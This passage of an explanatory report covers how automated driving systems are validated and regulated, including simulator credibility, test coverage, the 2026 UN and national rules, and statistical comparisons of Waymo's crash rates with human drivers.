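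- **Usage of the environment.** Is the tester using the simulator for the conditions it was checked in, or applying a brake model measured on dry asphalt to an icy road?

Looking at all three makes sense, because a simulator can match a hundred track tests and still produce wrong results when used for a different purpose. Matching track tests also can't show how often fog occurs on real roads, so the tester has to justify that frequency separately.

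Newer simulators may also be harder to qualify. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, an automated driving developer that contributed to the document, told Highways News that he hopes it will expand to cover the latest advances in simulation. His comment suggests that the document doesn't yet fully cover generative world models. Their errors are harder to check than those of a brake model, because a network that renders a pedestrian correctly in a thousand scenes may omit one in the next.

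### Ten billion simulated miles

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2007, has a more basic objection. In *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, an interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (肖, 2026), he responds to an American company's claim of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident, which he considers technically meaningless. By the rule of three, 10 billion accident-free miles on representative real roads would put the accident rate below 0.03 per 100 million miles, about a thirty-seventh of human driving's rate for deaths alone.

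He gives two reasons. Simulated miles must be tied to real ones, and the company must state the conditions, such as weather, road and vehicle configuration. Ten billion miles on an empty, sunny motorway would provide very little evidence about driving in a city at night. More fundamentally, he says engineers need a coverage criterion, a way to show that their tests include every kind of dangerous situation. He says there is a mature theory of coverage for conventional software but none for automated vehicles, so there is no scientific basis for asserting that a robotaxi is safe.

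Sifakis has a stake in this question because he became chief scientific adviser to the AI centre of Caocao, a Chinese ride-hailing company with its own robotaxis, in June 2026. Caocao breaks driving into parts, such as picking up passengers, and tests each separately. Sifakis estimates that driving consists of about 15 kinds of manoeuvre, and acknowledges that testing the combinations is harder than testing each one. There are $15^5$, or about 760,000, possible sequences of five manoeuvres, before the tester varies the weather or the traffic.

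A tester can measure coverage without listing every possible situation. ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025) describes how to evaluate test cases by their frequency, criticality and complexity, and how to evaluate how well a set of tests covers the system's requirements and operational domain. A developer can then show which kinds of situation the tests include, how common each is, and how often the car fails in it. Unlike a total mileage, these results include the conditions under which the car was tested.

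Coverage in conventional software is also weaker than a proof. A test suite can run every line of a program and still miss an error that occurs for only one input value. If Sifakis's criterion means a guarantee that no dangerous situation is missing, most conventional software doesn't meet it either.

Still, the result depends on how finely the developer divides the situations. If "another vehicle cuts in" is a single category, one run covers it. In the truck study by Warner and colleagues, random cut-ins covered this category without a collision, although a targeted search showed collisions were possible.

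A catalogue of situations also needs an estimate of what it leaves out. If $w_k$ is the share of real encounters in category $k$, $p_k$ the failure rate there and $w_{\text{new}}$ the share of encounters that fit no category, then

$$P_{\text{fail}} \le \sum_k w_k\,p_k + w_{\text{new}}.$$

The last term is a worst case in which the car fails in every situation outside the catalogue. The standard Good–Turing estimate of $w_{\text{new}}$ is roughly the number of categories that have occurred exactly once, divided by the number of recorded encounters. If 20 categories occurred once each in 100,000 encounters on real roads, about one encounter in 5,000 will be of a new kind. Even if only one category had occurred exactly once, the developer would have to record more than a million real encounters to get this estimate below one in a million. Simulated encounters can't replace real ones, because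 a simulator produces only the kinds of situation that its designers or training data put into it.

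## What do regulators require, and what has road experience shown?

Regulators can't establish that a car is safe with a fixed list of tests, because no list covers every driving situation. A system that fails in one encounter out of 100 still has a 60% chance of passing 50 independent tests. The rules that the United Nations vehicle forum approved in June 2026 therefore focus on how the manufacturer finds and controls risks.

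### The UN rules

The forum voted for two texts on 24 June. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale and which recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 covers the same subject for countries with other systems, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to Connected Automated Driving (2026), a European information platform, the central principle is that an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human.

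The manufacturer must have a safety management system: procedures for finding hazards, assigning responsibility and controlling changes from design to retirement. Auditors check these procedures. The manufacturer must also test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that each test environment is credible. ISO/PAS 34506 offers one way to do this for simulators. After deployment, the manufacturer must monitor and report how the vehicles perform, and each vehicle must carry a data recorder.

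The results go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the glare problem described earlier, the manufacturer might claim that when low sun blinds the car's camera, the car still avoids pedestrians as well as a careful driver does. The evidence could include track tests of a second sensor that works in glare, simulations in which the car slows down when both sensors' readings are uncertain, and recordings that show how often glare lasts for a whole approach. An assessor can challenge each part separately, for example by asking whether the recordings include winter mornings.

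A safety case can also look complete even if it omits a hazard. Uber's software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and a safety case written by the same engineers could easily have had the same gap. Monitoring can reveal such a gap only after cars have encountered the hazard on the road.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) records that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also stresses that there is no single performance metric. This approach suits a technology that changes quickly, but two competent assessors could disagree about the same safety case. The guidance document should reduce such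 disagreements by explaining each requirement with examples. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet law. A legal notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. It will not apply in a country that objects. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News had expected it to enter into force about a month after the vote. The GTR binds manufacturers only where a country writes it into national law.

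### Europe, China and the United States

The EU already has its own rules. The original text of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers driverless vehicles that serve a fixed area, vehicles that run on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking. It has since been amended, and the current version dates from March 2026. Like the UN rules, the regulation requires a safety management system, credible simulation and reports on the vehicles' operation on the road.

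It also names several of the perception problems from earlier sections. Its definition of operational safety includes hazards from missed and false detections and from fog, even if no part of the vehicle has broken. Its critical scenarios include low sun that dazzles a camera, so a manufacturer can't treat glare as outside the scope of the approval.

The UN benchmark, a "competent and careful" driver, is stricter than the EU one. The EU text defines risk as unreasonable if it is higher overall than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations, and that comparison includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. If careless driving caused half of all crashes but accounted for very few miles, a careful driver's crash rate would be about half the average. A car with a crash rate 30% below average would then meet the EU benchmark but not the UN one.

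China's mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, takes effect in July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the corresponding national regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions.

The United States voted for the GTR, but it has no federal standard for how well an automated system must drive. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) says the agency began work on such requirements in March 2026. US law requires a safety standard to be practicable and objective, with test procedures that let a manufacturer confirm its vehicle complies. A safety case does not easily meet these criteria because its strength depends on an assessor's judgement. A fixed test is easier to enforce, but developers can tune a system to pass it.

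In July, NHTSA announced ASCEND, a three-year, $5 million consortium that will gather data for performance standards. The same week, it granted the developer Zoox the first commercial exemption for a robotaxi. According to the law firm Hunton (2026), the vehicle is partly exempt from eight standards, which cover demisting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, window glass and two kinds of occupant protection. All eight concern the vehicle's equipment, so even full compliance would not show that the driving policy is safe.

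The exemption's conditions let NHTSA issue "operational authorizations", which may start with a small area and expand as the system develops. NHTSA can also change the terms when a safety problem arises. This suits software that changes often, since approval can depend on the current version. Zoox still needs permits from the states where it wants to operate.

Companies must also report crashes to NHTSA. The agency simplified the reporting rules in June 2025, and from then until the end of the year it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems. By July 2026, its follow-up on reports about these systems and about driver-assistance systems had contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls. But companies don't have to report their mileage, which NHTSA would need to calculate a fleet's crash rate.

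### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, voluntarily publishes its mileage, which its own researchers used in a peer-reviewed 2025 study. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and draws its human benchmarks from police-reported crashes and state mileage data. The website Human Progress gives the main results as 96% fewer intersection crashes with a reported injury, 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists. The website leaves out the confidence intervals, which matter most for the rarer crash types.

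The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), has been submitted to a journal. It covers about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, and 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas. The human data exclude freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time.

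| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Hits the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
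| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The overall rate is 68% lower than the human rate, a difference too large for chance to explain. For pedestrians and cyclists, the intervals include both a large reduction and a large increase. The cyclist result is also the opposite of the one in Waymo's study, but the two studies count crashes differently, and three crashes are too few to show which result is right. The studies' samples aren't independent, since they cover many of the same cars and miles, and both studies rely on mileage that Waymo reported.

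Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes. Waymo had 25 crashes in San Francisco, so the reduction there could be anywhere from about 4% to 56%. Waymo's overall rate is still 67% lower when each city's human crash rate is weighted by Waymo's miles there, so the mix of cities does not explain the overall result.

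The mix of roads could matter more. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. This suggests that Waymo's cars drove more on slow streets, but nobody has published the mileage by speed limit needed to correct for it.

The human average is also an easier benchmark than the careful driver in the UN rules. Teoh and colleagues note that the average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. Careful drivers would match Waymo's overall rate if their crash rate were about a third of the average, which is possible, but the study doesn't measure careful drivers' crash rate.

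### Which crashes count?

Human drivers rarely call the police over a scraped bumper, but until June 2025 companies had to report any contact to NHTSA. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 64 of the 372 driverless Waymo incidents in their final sample.

The result depends on this judgement. If all 372 incidents counted, Waymo's rate would be 7.4 per million miles, 83% higher than the human rate. The two rates would be equal if 139 of the 308 excluded incidents (45%) were ones that people normally report, which is unlikely. Across all companies, the federal reports record police involvement in only 16% of the excluded incidents.

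Teoh and colleagues' count is not conservative, although they regard it as such because the police were involved in only 68% of the "yes" cases and 42% of the "maybe" cases. The excluded group is much larger, and applying the three groups' percentages to the whole sample gives about 180 incidents with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted as reportable. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless cars, counting incidents by police involvement would raise the total from 64 to about 83. Waymo's rate would then be 59% lower than the human rate instead of 68%, which is still a large advantage.

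Towing is also an unreliable sign of a serious crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an independent preprint, found 791 reports in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Damage can't explain this gap, since the automated vehicle is often standing still when another vehicle hits it. Operators also tow lightly damaged cars that can't resume automated driving.

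Insurance claims don't depend on what people tell the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for the general driving population. Compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Liability claims cover harm that the insured party may have to pay for, so they largely leave out crashes caused by someone else. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes, which helps explain why claims fell more than crashes did.

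### Empty cars and injuries

Waymo's injury rate is 81% lower than that of human drivers, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so nobody inside them could be hurt. Among crashes of empty cars, 19% caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 45% among crashes of occupied cars. If the share had been 45% for empty cars too, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21. Waymo's rate would then be about 66% lower than the human rate, counting unknown outcomes for both, which is close to the reduction in crashes overall. Empty cars could therefore explain most of the amount by which the reduction in injuries exceeds the reduction in crashes. This calculation is rough because cars with passengers may use different streets at different times.

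Jang found the same effect in reports from all operators. Of the more serious driverless crashes, 28% involved an injury, compared with 66% for human drivers. The figure was 44% for occupied driverless cars, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

His study compares types of crash instead of rates, so it can include companies that publish no mileage. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path each made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, under every definition of a reportable crash that he tried. A smaller share does not necessarily mean a lower rate, because a fleet's share of turning crashes also shrinks if it has more crashes of other types. But Waymo's crash rates fell most for similar types.

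Jang used a language model to classify the crashes from the operators' written accounts. Where he could check the crash type against other data, the model was right 74% of the time. It tended to label too many crashes as single-vehicle, so correcting its errors would strengthen the finding about single-vehicle crashes. The data don't allow a similar check for turning crashes, so the finding about those is less certain.

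### Deaths

No driverless Waymo car was involved in a reported fatal crash in the IIHS study. Human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and would have none about 33% of the time. The absence of fatal crashes is therefore compatible with a fatality risk as high as that of human drivers.

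By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is no higher than the human rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles. EVwire (2026) reports the company's own figures of more than 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026 and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. A fleet with the human rate would average almost five fatal crashes over that distance, so a count of fatal crashes would start to be informative. But EVwire's summary combines deaths with serious injuries. A proper comparison would also have to account for new cities and software versions, and for any freeway driving, which the human rate excludes.

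### Incidents that a crash rate leaves out

A November 2026 opinion piece in Streetsblog points out that crash statistics miss vehicles that block emergency services or pass a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. To explain such incidents, investigators need a record of what the perception software output and how the policy responded, like the one in the NTSB's reconstruction of the Tempe crash. The press reports and official letters on the following incidents contain no comparable record, so any attribution to perception or policy is tentative.

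Republic World's *Waymo To Defend Self-Driving Safety Record, Warn on China* (2026) reports that NHTSA and the NTSB had both opened investigations of Waymo by February 2026. Waymo robotaxis had driven past school buses while children were getting on or off, and one had struck a child near a school. According to Teoh and colleagues, the child was nine years old and had minor injuries.

It is unclear from the published accounts whether perception missed the buses' signals or the policy responded wrongly to them. The situation was foreseeable, because US traffic law specifies when drivers must stop for a school bus. An engineer could write the rule in temporal logic and check it in every simulated run. The repeated failures suggest that Waymo's tests left out important variants, such as a bus partly hidden by another vehicle, or did not reproduce them well enough.

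**Emergency scenes.** On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The letter names no company, though The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* says the details point towards Waymo.

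NHTSA calls this a "functional insufficiency", meaning that the system lacked an ability it needed even though nothing had broken. The term covers both perception problems, such as failing to detect a flare, and policy problems, such as detecting an ambulance but stopping in its path. The agency also says that emergency scenes are not rare edge cases. If it is right, ordinary scenario tests should have included them, and developers can't blame these failures on the limits of rare-event testing.

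Streetsblog proposes that manufacturers identify situations where normal driving rules may conflict with an officer's instructions, then demonstrate what the car does in each and what happens when its confidence drops. This would work for known conflicts but would not show how many others the manufacturer had overlooked.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.4 million Tesla vehicles equipped with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) after four collisions in reduced visibility. This driver-assistance system requires a person to watch the road and take over when necessary. Republic World's February 2026 report lists the investigation but gives neither an outcome nor a technical cause. The conditions suggest a perception failure, but a driving policy that didn't slow down in reduced visibility would also be at fault, and a driver who didn't intervene might be too.

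At a Senate hearing in February, a Tesla executive said in written testimony that cars using the system drive 5.1 million miles on average between major collisions, compared with a US average of 699,000. This figure covers the system together with its human supervisor, in all weather conditions combined. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of the miles are in fog and that the collision rate there is 50 times as high as elsewhere. The cars would then have one major collision every 7.6 million miles outside fog and one every 150,000 miles in fog, so the overall average isn't enough to answer NHTSA's question. To answer it, Tesla would have to report collisions and mileage in poor visibility separately, along with a human rate for the same conditions.

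In December 2025, a power outage across San Francisco stranded Waymo's robotaxis. On 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for fireworks, its cars got stuck again and blocked traffic lanes and shuttle buses. News Anyway describes both events but doesn't give a technical cause for either. They look most like scenarios that Waymo had not tested adequately, because the main problem was that many cars stopped at once.

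Tests of one car at a time can miss this kind of failure, where a single cause affects everything at once, as glare does. In an invented example, 1,000 cars each need two minutes of help from a remote operator once every 500 minutes. On an ordinary day, the requests keep four operators busy, and a team of 20 seems more than enough. If an outage makes every car ask for help at about the same time, that team needs 100 minutes to help them all.

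San Francisco's mayor responded to the two events by asking California to make operators prove that they can clear stalled cars quickly, reroute during emergencies, share live data with local agencies and cope with surges in traffic and demand. He has little legal authority to set such requirements himself. The European Commission has proposed additions to the new UN rules. Its candidate amendments of October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.
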